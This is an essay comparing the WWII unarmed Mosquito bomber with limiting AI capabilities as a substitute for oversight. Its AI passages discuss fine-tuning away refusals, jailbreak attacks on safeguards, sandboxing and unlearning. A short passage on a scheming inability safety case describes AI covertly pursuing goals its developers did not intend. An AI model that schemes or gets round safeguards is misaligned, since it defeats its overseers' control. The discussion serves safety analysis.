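# Speed Instead of Guns: The Unarmed Mosquito and Whether Limiting AI Capabilities Can Replace Oversight

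## What is being compared: unarmed bombers and limited AI systems

The de Havilland Mosquito was a British bomber of the Second World War with two engines, a mostly wooden airframe, and a crew of two. Most bombers of the time carried gunners to fight off attackers, but the Mosquito had no guns and was meant to outrun German fighters. According to Hendrix (2019), in *The RAF's 'Wooden Wonder'*, the missing guns were more controversial at the time than the wooden construction. The Australian War Memorial's *de Havilland Mosquito* lists up to 1,814 kilograms of bombs as the only armament of a late bomber version. De Havilland also built fighter versions, some with eight guns, but the comparison here is with the bomber.

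AI developers face a roughly similar choice. They can watch what a system does and step in when something goes wrong, or they can build it so that it cannot do the harmful thing, and then perhaps watch it less or not at all. No published author seems to have compared the two cases, so the comparison here is a way to test an argument and does not represent an established school of thought. It is useful because the Mosquito's designers did leave out the gunners, and the RAF recorded the results.

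### Fighters, turrets and losses

An interceptor is a fighter aircraft that goes up to catch a bomber and shoot it down, and catching the bomber is much of the difficulty. If a fighter starts ten miles behind a bomber and flies 20 mph faster, it needs half an hour to close the gap. In that time, a bomber flying at 300 mph covers 150 miles, which may be enough to get home. A fighter of equal speed never closes the gap, though it can still attack if it is already ahead of the bomber or high above it.

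Here, "margin" means the gap between what a threat can do and what it would need to do to cause harm. For a fighter chasing a bomber, the margin is the extra speed it would need to catch up. This depends on both aircraft, and the enemy designs the fighter. The Air Ministry, which ordered the RAF's aircraft, worried that a bomber that was faster for the moment would have no defence once the enemy had faster fighters. Hendrix thinks it was right to worry.

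Bombers ordinarily carried turrets for protection, rotating mounts from which a gunner could aim in many directions. A turret adds weight, needs a gunner, and sticks out into the airflow, so it slows the aircraft. Tests of a Mosquito with mock turrets showed a large drop in speed.

Comparing the two approaches requires a loss rate, which is the number of aircraft lost divided by the number of sorties, a sortie being one flight by one aircraft. If 100 bombers set out and 4 fail to return, the loss rate is 4 percent. Crews flew many sorties, so even a small loss rate added up. At 4 percent, the chance of surviving thirty sorties is 0.96^30, or about 29 percent. At 1 percent, it is about 74 percent. The argument for leaving out the guns depends on loss rates because a difference of a few percentage points decided whether most crews lived.

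### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. A program, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It runs the model on a vast number of examples and keeps adjusting the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This stage gives the model its broad knowledge.

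Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it costs far less than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model to read X-ray images better, but a criminal might also use fine-tuning to stop a model from refusing criminal requests. The criminal needs a way to change the model's weights. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and change them, and the developer cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them.

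Because a model's knowledge is not stored in separate files by subject, a developer who wants a model to know no virology must either keep virology papers out of its training or try to train the knowledge away later.

A model by itself only returns outputs. An agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers make one by surrounding a model with software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory, and the ability to run code or edit files. The system includes both the model and the surrounding software, and a developer can put a limit in the model's weights or in that software.

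### Capability limits and oversight

A capability limit is a feature of a system's design or training that leaves it unable to do a harmful thing, whoever asks and whether or not anyone is watching. A robotic lawn mower, for example, cannot write a fraudulent email, even if its owner wants it to and nobody is supervising it, but it can still injure someone's foot. Each limit concerns a particular harm, so a system with one may still be very capable of causing other harms.

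Training a model to refuse requests is different from limiting what it can do. Most chatbots are trained to decline to explain how to build a bomb, but the knowledge may still be in the weights, where a clever request can bring it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cites a competition that found over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use. A model that has never learned the chemistry cannot reveal it, however the request is worded.

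Oversight means that people or other programs observe what an AI system does and can stop or correct it. Monitoring is the observing part. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital example in which an AI tool examines head scans for bleeding, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability, and a radiologist checks the result and corrects any errors. The paper's definition covers only human overseers, but in practice programs such as classifiers also do much of the work. Classifiers sort requests or outputs into categories and flag the dangerous ones.

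The two ideas are easy to tell apart in the garden and hospital examples. But people have to maintain some limits, and the distinction is less clear in those cases.

### Limits on purpose, knowledge and reach

A developer can limit what a system is for. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins very well but has no way of acting on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, "Scientist AI", as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. It would help researchers do science but would not be an agent and would pursue no goals in the world. It could also serve as a guardrail on other AI systems by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would break the safety rules and blocking the action if that chance were too high. In that role, a limited system would help oversee an unlimited one rather than replace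 oversight.

A developer can also limit what a system knows. Data filtering removes texts on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning alters a trained model to remove knowledge. Either way, the limit is in the weights, so every copy of them has it, though someone with the weights and the right texts may be able to teach the model the subject.

A developer can also limit what a system can reach, usually with a sandbox, a closed environment in which an agent can run code, for instance, but has no internet connection and can touch only certain files. The model keeps all its skills but lacks the means to use some of them. Whether this belongs with the other limits is debatable. Bengio and colleagues put sandboxing under monitoring and control, apart from the safeguards that developers build into the model's weights. That is reasonable, because the model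 is just as capable outside the sandbox, and anyone who obtains the weights can run it there. But a sound sandbox works whether or not anyone is watching, which is the test in the definition above, so it counts here as a capability limit on the system, though not on the model.

Casper and Mindermann divide the field slightly differently, into limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their example of limited autonomy is sandboxing, which corresponds to a limit on reach, and their example of limited generality is unlearning, which corresponds to a limit on knowledge. By limited intelligence they mean using a system no more intelligent than the job requires. This has no exact match among the three limits above but is closest to a limit on purpose. Their reasoning still applies to those limits. The systems that are hardest to control combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and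 removing any one of these helps a lot. A future self-driving car that drove better than any human would be autonomous and highly intelligent at its task, but they see a negligible risk of people losing control of it because it could only drive.

### Who is the bomber?

The comparison can be read in two ways, which lead to different arguments. In the first, the misuse reading, the AI product is the bomber, the fighters are people who want to use it for harm, and monitoring takes the place of the guns. A developer who leaves out dangerous knowledge is like de Havilland leaving out the turrets. Even attackers with unrestricted access to the product can't get what they want from it.

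When the comparison is applied to loss of control, the AI is the fighter and the bomber is whatever the AI might harm, which in the worst case is everybody. Limiting the AI's capabilities keeps the fighter too slow to catch the bomber.

| In the air | Misuse reading | Loss-of-control reading |
|---|---|---|
| The bomber | The AI product | People and the systems they depend on |
| The interceptor | Someone trying to misuse the product | The AI system itself |
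| Guns and gunners | Monitoring of requests and outputs | Monitoring of what the AI does |
| The speed advantage | The product lacks what the misuser needs | The AI lacks the knowledge, purpose or access to do the harm |

The same limit can fit both readings. Filtering virology out of a model's training data hinders a would-be poisoner, and it also leaves an agent that has gone wrong with less knowledge to use. The readings differ in where the threat comes from and who can make it stronger.

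De Havilland made the Mosquito a better bomber by leaving out the guns. It was faster, which also protected it, and it needed fewer crew and was simpler to build. Limits, by contrast, tend to make an AI system a worse product. Unlearning removes some legitimate uses along with the dangerous ones, and an agent in a sandbox cannot do jobs that require it to act outside, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Casper and Mindermann add that systems with such limits are not always competitive in practice. A developer may make up for some of this loss by spending less on oversight, which is also expensive and, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), can even undermine the main attraction of agents, their autonomy. Even so, the developer usually has to give up some performance to get the protection.

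### Replace, or only reduce?

Limiting what an AI system can do is an appealing substitute for oversight because a limit that holds doesn't require anyone to act at the moment of danger. For oversight to work, a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. Where these are missing, approval becomes largely a formality, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Agents make oversight harder because they can work at a speed and scale that no person can follow, sometimes through other agents, and some of what they do cannot be undone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further, arguing that overseeing wears down the abilities it requires.

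A capability limit replaces oversight for a particular harm, such as an AI system helping someone make a dangerous virus, if the chance of that harm stays acceptably low without monitoring. It must stay low whoever uses the system and for as long as anyone uses it. If the chance rises to an unacceptable level once monitoring is removed, the limit has at best reduced the need for oversight, by leaving overseers fewer things to check or more time to check them.

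The weaker claim, that capability limits can work alongside human oversight, is much easier to defend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* presents restrictions as a way to reduce reviewers' workload, because if an agent can do little of consequence without further authorisation, people can save their attention for the decisions that matter. Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as one layer of a larger safety structure because it cannot deal with every risk.

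An argument for the stronger claim can depend on an unstated assumption of oversight. Google DeepMind made an inability argument, a case that a system is safe because tests show it cannot cause a particular harm. The harm here was scheming, in which an AI covertly works towards goals that its developers did not intend. One objection in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is that the argument assumed, without demonstrating, that AI systems working inside the company would face oversight at least as strong and effective as its human employees do. If the objection is right, the safety case rested partly on human oversight as well as on the AI's inability to scheme.

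The answer may also depend on which overseer is meant. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between the radiologist who corrects a single report, the developer who watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy over many cases, and the compliance officer who can require the hospital to have the model retrained. A good enough limit might remove the need for the radiologist's checks, but someone would still have to find out whether the limit held after the next round of fine-tuning.

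## The case for a bomber without guns, 1935 to 1941

Other companies had built bombers that relied on speed in the 1930s, before de Havilland did. Fighters had caught up with those bombers by the time the Air Ministry had to decide about the Mosquito, so the officials who doubted it had a recent example to support their view.

### Fast bombers and the fighters that caught them

In 1935 Lord Rothermere, owner of the *Daily Mail*, gave the RAF "Britain First", a twin-engined aeroplane that the Bristol company had built to his specifications as the Type 142. The biplane fighters of the day could not catch it. Bristol developed it into a bomber, the Blenheim, and the Air Ministry ordered 150 in August 1935, ten months before the first one flew. The Blenheim's top speed was 285 mph, which the military history site Weapons and Warfare puts about 40 mph above that of Europe's biplane fighters.

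Germany had a similar aircraft, the Dornier 17, which won several speed records at the 1937 air races in Switzerland, but military equipment slowed it down. In the Spanish Civil War a loaded Dornier could not get away from fighters, and the Germans had to add guns.

The Hurricane and the Spitfire ended the lead of both bombers. These monoplane fighters had eight guns each, while a fast bomber could usually bring only one to bear. They were already reaching RAF squadrons when the New Zealand Herald's *FASTEST BOMBER* (1938) printed the Blenheim's performance figures that December. The Dornier suffered badly in the Battle of Britain in 1940, five years after the Type 142 appeared, and Germany stopped building it that year. *BRITAIN FIRST*, a newspaper report from early 1940, still ranked the Blenheim among the most advanced aircraft of its class.

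Irons (2009) explains in *The Relentless Offensive* that bombers became faster as designers learned to cut drag, or air resistance, with smooth metal skins, wings without struts, and wheels that folded away. Bombers had some of these improvements while most fighters were still biplanes, but fighter designers could adopt them too. Leaving out the guns gives a bomber an advantage that is harder to copy, because a fighter without guns is useless. But the bomber still has to carry bombs and enough fuel to take them a long way.

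Fighters also had trouble finding bombers. In RAF exercises in the summer of 1934, the defenders intercepted only two out of five bombers. Radar, which detects aircraft by the radio waves they reflect, removed much of that difficulty. Britain tested it successfully in February 1935, and Irons judges that by 1939 German radar was at least as good as Britain's.

### Volkert's memorandum

In May 1937 George Volkert, chief designer at the aircraft company Handley Page, wrote a twenty-page memorandum in favour of an unarmed bomber. He did not present the idea as new, and wrote that others had already suggested it. For comparison he used P.13/36, an Air Ministry specification of September 1936 for a twin-engined bomber that could fly at 275 mph at 15,000 feet. wuzak, a contributor to an aviation history forum, has copied out his calculations. These are the figures for a flight of 1,000 miles:

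| | Armed bomber (P.13/36) | Volkert's unarmed bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 4 | 2 |
| Guns and ammunition | 664 lb | none |
| Empty weight | 18,350 lb | 16,447 lb |
| Bombs | 1,000 lb | 3,000 lb |
| Total weight | 25,773 lb | 24,608 lb |
| Cruising speed | 278 mph | 300 mph |
| Aircraft needed to carry 36,000 lb of bombs | 36 | 12 |
| Men needed to carry 36,000 lb of bombs | 144 | 24 |

The guns and ammunition weighed very little. Most of the weight saving was in the empty aircraft, which was 1,903 pounds lighter because it had no turrets and a simpler structure, since gunners did not need to move about inside the fuselage. Volkert used the saving to carry more bombs, and his aircraft was still lighter overall.

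The unarmed bomber therefore did not have to be safer per sortie to be the better choice. On Volkert's figures, its loss rate could be three times that of the armed bomber before it lost more aircraft for the same weight of bombs, and six times before it lost more men. The advantage was smaller at the longest range, where 5 aircraft and 15 men could deliver the same weight of bombs as 10 aircraft and 60 men. Volkert put a lot of weight on the saving in men because he expected skilled aircrew to be scarce.

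He was less convincing about how the bombers would survive. He wanted them to fly in cloud, avoid concentrations of fighters and stay on the ground on clear days, which he thought would make the chance of interception remote. As wuzak points out, radar changed that. Radar stations could detect bombers that pilots could not see in cloud.

Captain R. N. Liptrot, who held a research post at the Air Ministry, calculated that Volkert's bomber would be faster than the new Spitfire. He made his response provocative to start an argument, and he succeeded. Opponents conceded that the design had merit but doubted it would stay faster than enemy fighters for long. Over the winter of 1938–39, the RAF's most senior officers agreed to a formal specification and prototypes. The operational requirements department nevertheless concluded that a "speed bomber" had no significant advantage over the bombers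 already planned.

### How de Havilland dropped the guns

De Havilland came to the idea from civil aviation. Its Comet racer had won the 1934 air race from England to Australia, and its Albatross airliner cruised at 210 mph. Both were wooden and very streamlined. In April 1938 the company estimated how an Albatross would perform as a bomber if its four small engines were replaced with two Rolls-Royce Merlins, the engine used in the Spitfire.

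On 7 July 1938 Geoffrey de Havilland, the company's founder, wrote to Air Marshal Sir Wilfrid Freeman, responsible for research and development at the Air Ministry. Freeman was a sympathetic reader. According to HistoryNet, a history magazine's website, he had commanded a squadron of de Havilland DH-4 bombers in the First World War, and the DH-4 had been faster than many fighters. The letter was mostly about materials. De Havilland expected a war to cause shortages of aluminium and steel but not of wood, and wood was at least as strong for its weight as either metal, though weaker in tension.

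In a second letter, on 27 July, de Havilland told Freeman that no aircraft with two Merlins could meet P.13/36, because the designer would have to give up either speed or load. For example, a large bomber with turrets could carry 4,000 pounds of bombs for 1,500 miles, but would reach only 260 mph. He thought leaving out surplus equipment would give a better compromise, though he had not yet concluded that all the defensive guns were surplus.

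On 4 October 1938 the company worked out figures for another bomber derived from the Albatross, with two Merlins and a crew of three. It would have six or eight forward-firing guns, one or two hand-aimed guns and a tail turret. It would weigh 19,000 pounds loaded and have a top speed of 300 mph. The Air Ministry showed little interest when it met the company that month, and asked it to make wings for other firms' bombers instead.

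De Havilland may well have discussed leaving out the guns in 1938, but the unarmed design was not complete that year, and the October design still had a tail turret. Hush-Kit's *The Mosquito Origin Story*, published in 2026, nonetheless repeats the common account that de Havilland offered the ministry an unarmed, scaled-down Albatross in 1938. The clearest statement of the new idea is in de Havilland's letter to Freeman of 20 September 1939, three weeks into the war. He now believed that a twin-engined bomber could have "a performance so outstanding that little defensive equipment would be needed". Even here he wrote "little" rather than "no", and that month his designers were still comparing single-engined and twin-engined bombers and estimating how guns would affect each.

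*Mosquito Genesis*, on Dinger's Aviation Pages, contrasts the popular story of a wonder designed in a few weeks against the ministry's wishes with two less dramatic accounts. One gives most of the credit to Freeman. The other follows the company through several unsatisfactory designs and a final dispute over rearward-facing guns.

The company changed its mind partly because of the size of the fuselage. Rickard (2007), in *De Havilland Mosquito: Introduction and Initial Development*, writes that the work on P.13/36 convinced de Havilland that everyone was making the fuselage too large. Much of that space was for gunners. With no turret, and only a pilot and a navigator aboard, the fuselage can be smaller. The designers can then use a smaller wing and carry less fuel for the same journey, which saves weight and drag in addition to the savings from removing the turret. The same engines can therefore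 push the aircraft faster, and fewer fighters will reach it. HistoryNet estimates that guns, ammunition, turrets and gunners could add up to a sixth of a heavy bomber's empty weight, or three tons on an American B-17.

### How much speed did the guns cost?

De Havilland's own estimates cannot show how much speed the bomber gained from leaving out the guns. The armed design of October 1938 had a top speed of 300 mph, and the specification for the unarmed bomber, written in January 1940, called for 400 mph. But the armed design was an adapted airliner design with a crew of three and an early version of the Merlin, while the unarmed bomber was a new, smaller aircraft with a crew of two and more powerful Merlins. The 100 mph difference includes the effect of all these changes.

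A rough calculation suggests that leaving out the guns accounts for only a small part of the difference in speed. The power an aircraft needs to overcome drag rises with about the cube of its speed. For an aircraft to fly at 400 mph instead of 300 mph on the same power, designers would have to cut its drag at any given speed to (300/400)^3, or about 42 percent, of the original, which they could not do by removing a turret alone.

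Volkert's two bombers are closer to a fair comparison, since he designed both around the same specification. The unarmed one cruised 22 mph faster. But he had also given it a thinner wing and a better fuselage shape, which account for some of the difference.

The best paper estimate, older than either, dates from 1935, when the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation research centre, studied a hypothetical bomber with two 1,000-horsepower Merlins, a wingspan of about 60 feet and a weight of 18,000 pounds. Without guns it would reach 329 mph, and a turret would slow it by 14 mph, to 315 mph. By the cube rule, (329/315)^3 is about 1.14, so the turret added roughly 14 percent to the drag. This estimate covers only the turret's direct effect and leaves out the further gains from designing a smaller aircraft around two men, which were central to de Havilland's case.

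### The stern chase

A gain of 14 mph may not sound like enough to replace a gunner. Its value depends on how fast the pursuing fighter is. For a chase from directly behind, the formula is:

time to catch = starting distance / speed difference

A fighter that starts 5 miles behind a bomber and flies 20 mph faster catches it in 15 minutes. At 400 mph, the fighter covers 100 miles in that time. If removing a turret makes the bomber 14 mph faster, the difference falls to 6 mph, the chase takes 50 minutes, and the fighter has to fly about 333 miles. Few fighters of the time could have kept up full speed for nearly that long. The same 14 mph matters much less against a fighter that is 100 mph faster than the armed bomber, which it would catch in 3 minutes. It would catch the unarmed one in about 3.5.

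So the ministry could be right that Germany would build faster fighters but wrong that this would leave the bomber defenceless. A fighter chasing from behind, as was usual, would often run out of fuel or time if it was only slightly faster than the bomber. It would need to be much faster to catch the bomber easily.

The formula does not apply to a fighter that is already ahead of the bomber or above it, and radar gave defenders enough warning to have fighters waiting there. A bomber crew relying on speed therefore also had to worry about how soon the enemy detected them. Flying faster helped here too, because it left the defenders less time to climb.

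The sceptics also assumed that fighters would go on getting faster, as they had throughout the 1930s. According to HistoryNet, nobody foresaw that the speed of propeller aircraft would level off in the mid-1940s. At very high speeds propellers lose efficiency and air compresses around the aircraft, so drag rises steeply and extra horsepower brings little extra speed. This limit favoured the Mosquito, though de Havilland had not predicted it. De Havilland was right about the effect of a small speed difference but had no good reason to expect the difference to stay small until jets arrived.

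### The dispute over an unarmed bomber

When war broke out, the Air Ministry became more willing to listen but still wanted guns. Officials suggested four machine guns, two firing forward and two backward, and a third crewman to share the work on long flights. The Air Council, which governed the RAF, asked for remotely controlled guns and a range of 3,000 miles with 4,000 pounds of bombs. De Havilland built mock-ups with a turret behind the cockpit to satisfy the ministry, and otherwise left the design alone.

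The company had also prepared estimates for a slightly larger aircraft with a four-gun tail turret, but at a meeting on 12 November 1939 Freeman had the requirement for defensive weapons dropped, at least on paper. The draft that followed specified a fast, light reconnaissance bomber capable of 400 mph.

Bomber Command, the part of the RAF that would have to fly it, disagreed. At a meeting on 12 December, its commander-in-chief refused to accept an unarmed bomber, but he wanted the aircraft to be suitable for reconnaissance. This gave Freeman a way to continue the project. A reconnaissance aircraft could more easily do without guns, since its crew only had to take photographs and get home, and the same airframe could carry bombs if the RAF later accepted an unarmed bomber.

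Some accounts name the commander-in-chief, Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, as one of the idea's supporters. In August 1939 he had urged the ministry to give a fast bomber the highest priority. William Sholto Douglas, the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff, successfully opposed him with the familiar argument that single-seat fighters would improve. But Douglas also authorised a prototype of an unarmed reconnaissance bomber from another company, Blackburn.

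One of Ludlow-Hewitt's remarks probably reconciles his two seemingly contradictory positions. "It is not an unarmed bomber that we require," he wrote, "but a Speed Bomber." He wanted speed and did not regard the absence of guns as a goal in itself. Someone with that view could ask for a very fast bomber in August and refuse one with no guns at all in December. He may instead have only disliked the word "unarmed", which describes the aircraft by what it lacks, but that would make his refusal in December harder to explain.

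On 1 January 1940 Freeman ordered one prototype of an unarmed light bomber and reconnaissance aircraft. It was to carry 1,000 pounds of bombs and have a range of 1,500 miles. On 1 March the ministry ordered 50 aircraft, including the prototype.

The next threat to the project came from its timing and had little to do with guns. In May 1940 Winston Churchill made Lord Beaverbrook, a newspaper owner, Minister of Aircraft Production. After the British army's evacuation from France, Beaverbrook wanted the factories to concentrate on aircraft that could defend Britain at once, and nobody expected the Mosquito to enter service before early 1942. HistoryNet reports that he told Freeman three times to stop work on it, but never in writing, and that Freeman ignored him. That account omits an interruption in June, when Beaverbrook and the Air Staff gave priority to five existing types and work on the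 prototype stopped, apparently because the design team could not get materials.

Freeman and Beaverbrook disagreed about much more than the Mosquito. In *Freeman’s 1940*, Antrobus (2023) uses their letters to trace Freeman's two attempts to leave the ministry that summer. The first, in August, followed Beaverbrook's plan to take aircraft production away from Freeman. By then the Mosquito was safe again, because Beaverbrook had restored its priority in July after de Havilland's general manager promised him 50 aircraft by December 1941. The company built only 20 that year and delivered the other 30 by mid-March 1942.

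Another reason the unarmed bomber survived its most difficult year was that the same airframe made a good armed fighter. In May 1940 the ministry had issued a specification for a long-range fighter version with four cannon and four machine guns, and Hendrix credits the need for fighters during the Battle of Britain and the Blitz with keeping the project alive. After the battle, the ministry changed its order for 50 aircraft to 30 fighters and 20 bombers.

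### What the trials measured

Geoffrey de Havilland's son, also called Geoffrey, made the first flight on 25 November 1940, less than eleven months after Freeman's order. The tail shook at around 240 mph, so the engineers tied tufts of wool to the aircraft to see how the air was moving. They found that disturbed air from behind the engines was striking the tail, and largely cured the shaking in February by reshaping the engine housings and the rear of the wing.

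In January 1941 the prototype Mosquito outpaced a Spitfire at 6,000 feet. In tests the next month at Boscombe Down, the RAF's experimental airfield, it reached 392 mph at 22,000 feet, compared with 360 mph at 19,500 feet for a Spitfire II. The official trials there recorded 388 mph. The Mosquito had about twice the Spitfire's surface area and twice its power, so on those numbers alone the two should have been about equally fast. The company had predicted that the Mosquito would be 20 mph faster, and it was 28 to 32 mph faster.

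This was strong evidence for the design, but the Spitfire II was only a stand-in for the fighters Germany would have when the Mosquito entered service, and fighters were already improving. Rickard gives the first photographic Mosquito a top speed of 382 mph when it entered service in 1941, compared with 369 mph for the newer Spitfire V. The lead had fallen to 13 mph within the year, much as the sceptics had predicted. According to the chase formula, a small lead was still useful and even a small deficit was tolerable, but the RAF could not count on the margin it had seen at Boscombe Down.

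The engineers also tested a turret's effect directly by fitting a mock one behind the prototype's cockpit. This was a much better test than comparing designs on paper, because the airframe and engines stayed the same. Hendrix gives no figure for the drop in speed, but it may well have been greater than the 14 mph estimated in 1935, since a turret adds proportionally more drag to an otherwise very smooth aircraft. But the test measured only the speed lost by adding a turret to an aircraft designed without one. If de Havilland had designed for gunners from the start, the whole aircraft would have been larger.

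The company also built two of the early fighters with turrets and later turned them into trainers. In June 1941 the ministry authorised mass production of the Mosquito, with orders for 176 fighters, 19 photographic aircraft, and 50 more whose role it had not decided. In July the engineers gave up on the turret, and the ministry confirmed that the 50 undecided aircraft would be bombers without guns.

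## The Mosquito in combat and the fighters built to catch it, 1942 to 1960

The first Mosquito bombers went to No. 105 Squadron in November 1941. The younger Geoffrey de Havilland flew one to the squadron's base to show the crews what it could do. According to History of War's *The de Havilland Mosquito as an Unarmed Bomber*, it impressed everyone except the air gunners, who were no longer needed. Production was slow, and the squadron did not fly its first Mosquito raid until 31 May 1942, when four aircraft bombed and photographed Cologne after the RAF's first thousand-bomber raid.

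Over the next three years the RAF flew the unarmed bomber first by day, mostly at low level, and later mostly high and at night. The loss rate in the first role was about fourteen times the rate in the second.

### Two loss rates

Bomber Command's No. 2 Group, which specialised in daylight raids, had most of the Mosquito bombers until the spring of 1943. After that the Mosquitos flew mainly with No. 8 Group, the Pathfinders, whose crews found targets at night and marked them with flares for the heavy bombers.

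Lancaster Archive's *Bomber Command Bomber Group Sorties and Loss Percentage By Aircraft Type* gives figures for each group, and Bomber Command Museum Archives' *Aircraft of Bomber Command* gives totals for the whole war. A few of Lancaster Archive's percentages do not match its own counts. For No. 2 Group's Blenheims it prints 3.4 percent, although 421 losses in 11,311 sorties make 3.7. The rates below come from the counts:

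| | Sorties | Aircraft lost | Loss rate | Chance of surviving 25 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito, No. 2 Group | 793 | 40 | 5.0% | 27% |
| Mosquito, No. 8 Group | 28,215 | 100 | 0.35% | 92% |
| Mosquito, whole war | 39,795 | 310 | 0.8% | 82% |
| Lancaster, whole war | 156,192 | 3,677 | 2.4% | 55% |
| Blenheim, whole war | 12,214 | 541 | 4.4% | 32% |

The last column is calculated as if every sortie carried the same risk. Chance cannot explain the gap between the two groups. At No. 8 Group's loss rate, 793 sorties would have resulted in about three aircraft lost instead of 40.

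One Mosquito, which its crews called "F for Freddie", flew 213 sorties, more than any other Allied bomber. An aircraft had a 47 percent chance of surviving that many sorties at No. 8 Group's loss rate, and about a one in 60,000 chance at No. 2 Group's.

The Mosquito's whole-war loss rate is the lowest of any type in the museum's table, but it is a poor measure of the unarmed bomber. It includes 8,802 sorties by No. 100 Group, whose Mosquitos were mostly armed fighters that hunted German night fighters. These sorties make up more than a fifth of the total and had a loss rate of 0.85 percent. The whole-war figures also include crashes in Britain, most of which are missing from the group figures. The groups' Mosquito losses add up to 229, 81 fewer than the museum's 310. Even if all 81 had belonged to No. 8 Group, its loss rate would have been 0.64 percent, about an eighth of No. 2 Group's.

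Whether the Mosquito did better than armed bombers depends on the group. In No. 2 Group, it had a higher loss rate than the Blenheim (3.7 percent of sorties), the Ventura (3.6 percent), the Boston (3.4 percent) and the Mitchell (2.7 percent). The Fortress did worse than the Mosquito, but it flew only 52 sorties. In No. 8 Group, the Lancaster's loss rate was 2.3 percent, more than six times the Mosquito's. Someone who judged the unarmed bomber in May 1943 on No. 2 Group's record alone could reasonably have called it a failure.

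The Mosquito also carried only two men, which Volkert, who had argued for an unarmed bomber in 1937, would have counted in its favour. If everyone aboard a lost aircraft is counted, No. 2 Group's Mosquitos lost about 10 men per 100 sorties and No. 8 Group's lost 0.7. Lancasters, with crews of seven, lost about 16 per 100 sorties over the whole war. Even in its worst period, the unarmed bomber lost fewer men per sortie, although a Lancaster delivered several times as many bombs each time.

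### Daylight raids and the Oslo fighters

By 1942 the Mosquito had lost most of the speed lead it had shown in trials. History of War reports that No. 105 Squadron found its bombers slightly faster than Germany's Focke-Wulf 190 fighter at sea level and slightly slower higher up. That was often enough to escape, as the chase formula would suggest. On 29 August 1942, Fw 190s attacked a formation of Mosquitos head-on over northern France, then turned to fire from behind, but the Mosquitos outran them.

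Most of the daylight losses probably did not involve a chase by fighters. In *Mosquito versus the German fighters*, a discussion on a military aviation forum, one contributor counted 22 losses in about 330 sorties from May to November 1942, or 6.7 percent. Anti-aircraft fire (flak) caused ten, fighters six, and pilots' or navigators' errors two. The other four are unexplained. These figures are unofficial and the sample is small, but even if fighters caused all four unexplained losses, they shot down only about 3 percent of the Mosquitos sent out.

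Speed gives much less protection against flak than against fighters, because a shell does not have to catch up with an aircraft flying towards the gun. It helps a little, since a fast bomber spends less time within range of each gun. Flying low hid the Mosquitos from radar until late, but it also brought them within range of the light guns around a target. Turrets would not have solved this either, since a bomber's gunners could do little about flak. Armed bombers suffered at low level too. According to a New Zealand history in the online collection NZETC, nearly a hundred Bostons, Venturas and Mosquitos raided the Philips radio works at Eindhoven in December 1942, and 13 were lost. It was No. 2 Group's largest raid up to that time.

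In August 1942 the squadron's new commander, Hughie Edwards, began timing low-level raids to reach the target twenty minutes before dark, so the crews could aim in daylight and escape at night. History of War states that the squadron lost no aircraft to fighters this way, but the forum count lists three losses to fighters in September and October. Perhaps those losses happened on raids timed differently.

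Fighters shot down one of those three over Oslo. On 25 September 1942 four Mosquitos left Scotland to bomb the headquarters of the Gestapo, the German secret police, and crossed the North Sea below 100 feet. Germany did not normally keep fighters at Oslo's airfield, but the Norwegian Nazi party was holding a congress in the city that day, and the Luftwaffe, the German air force, had just sent four Fw 190s to protect it. Observers spotted the Mosquitos on their way in, and two of the fighters took off in time.

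The Fw 190s caught the bombers over the target. One Mosquito crashed into a lake, killing both men aboard, and the other three escaped, one with cannon damage. The raid failed because one bomb did not explode and three others went through the building before exploding.

The Air Ministry's sceptics had expected the Mosquito to lose its lead over several years, but at Oslo it lost it because the Luftwaffe had moved four existing fighters to a new airfield. The margin the planners had counted on depended on both the aircraft's speed and the absence of fast fighters nearby, and the Luftwaffe could change the second overnight without the RAF knowing.

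Surprise also mattered over Berlin. On 30 January 1943 three Mosquitos of No. 105 Squadron arrived at eleven in the morning, when Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, was due to speak, and kept him off the air for more than an hour. That afternoon No. 139 Squadron timed a second raid to a speech by Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. This time the flak crews were ready and shot down one of the Mosquitos.

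### The move to night bombing

No. 2 Group left Bomber Command in the spring of 1943 to prepare for the invasion of France. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, refused to give up the group's two Mosquito squadrons, according to the history site Back to Normandy. He moved them to the Pathfinders, where No. 105 Squadron arrived in June and No. 139 in July (History of War, *The de Havilland Mosquito with the Pathfinders*).

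The Mosquitoes now flew mostly in the dark, but darkness alone does not explain their low losses. 429sqn.ca's *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45* lists 7,449 aircraft missing in 297,663 night sorties (2.5 percent) and 876 missing in 66,851 day sorties (1.3 percent). These figures show that German fighters could shoot down large numbers of bombers at night. They do not prove that day was safer, because much of the daylight flying came late in the war, when the Luftwaffe was weak and the Allies could provide escorts.

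The important difference for the Mosquito was that the fighters it met at night were slower. The Fw 190s and Messerschmitt 109s that defended Germany by day were about as fast as the Mosquito. Most night-fighter units had Messerschmitt 110s and Junkers 88s, larger twin-engined aircraft that were slowed further by radar, extra cannon and covers to hide the exhaust flames. Sending the Mosquito out at night restored the speed advantage it had lost in 1942.

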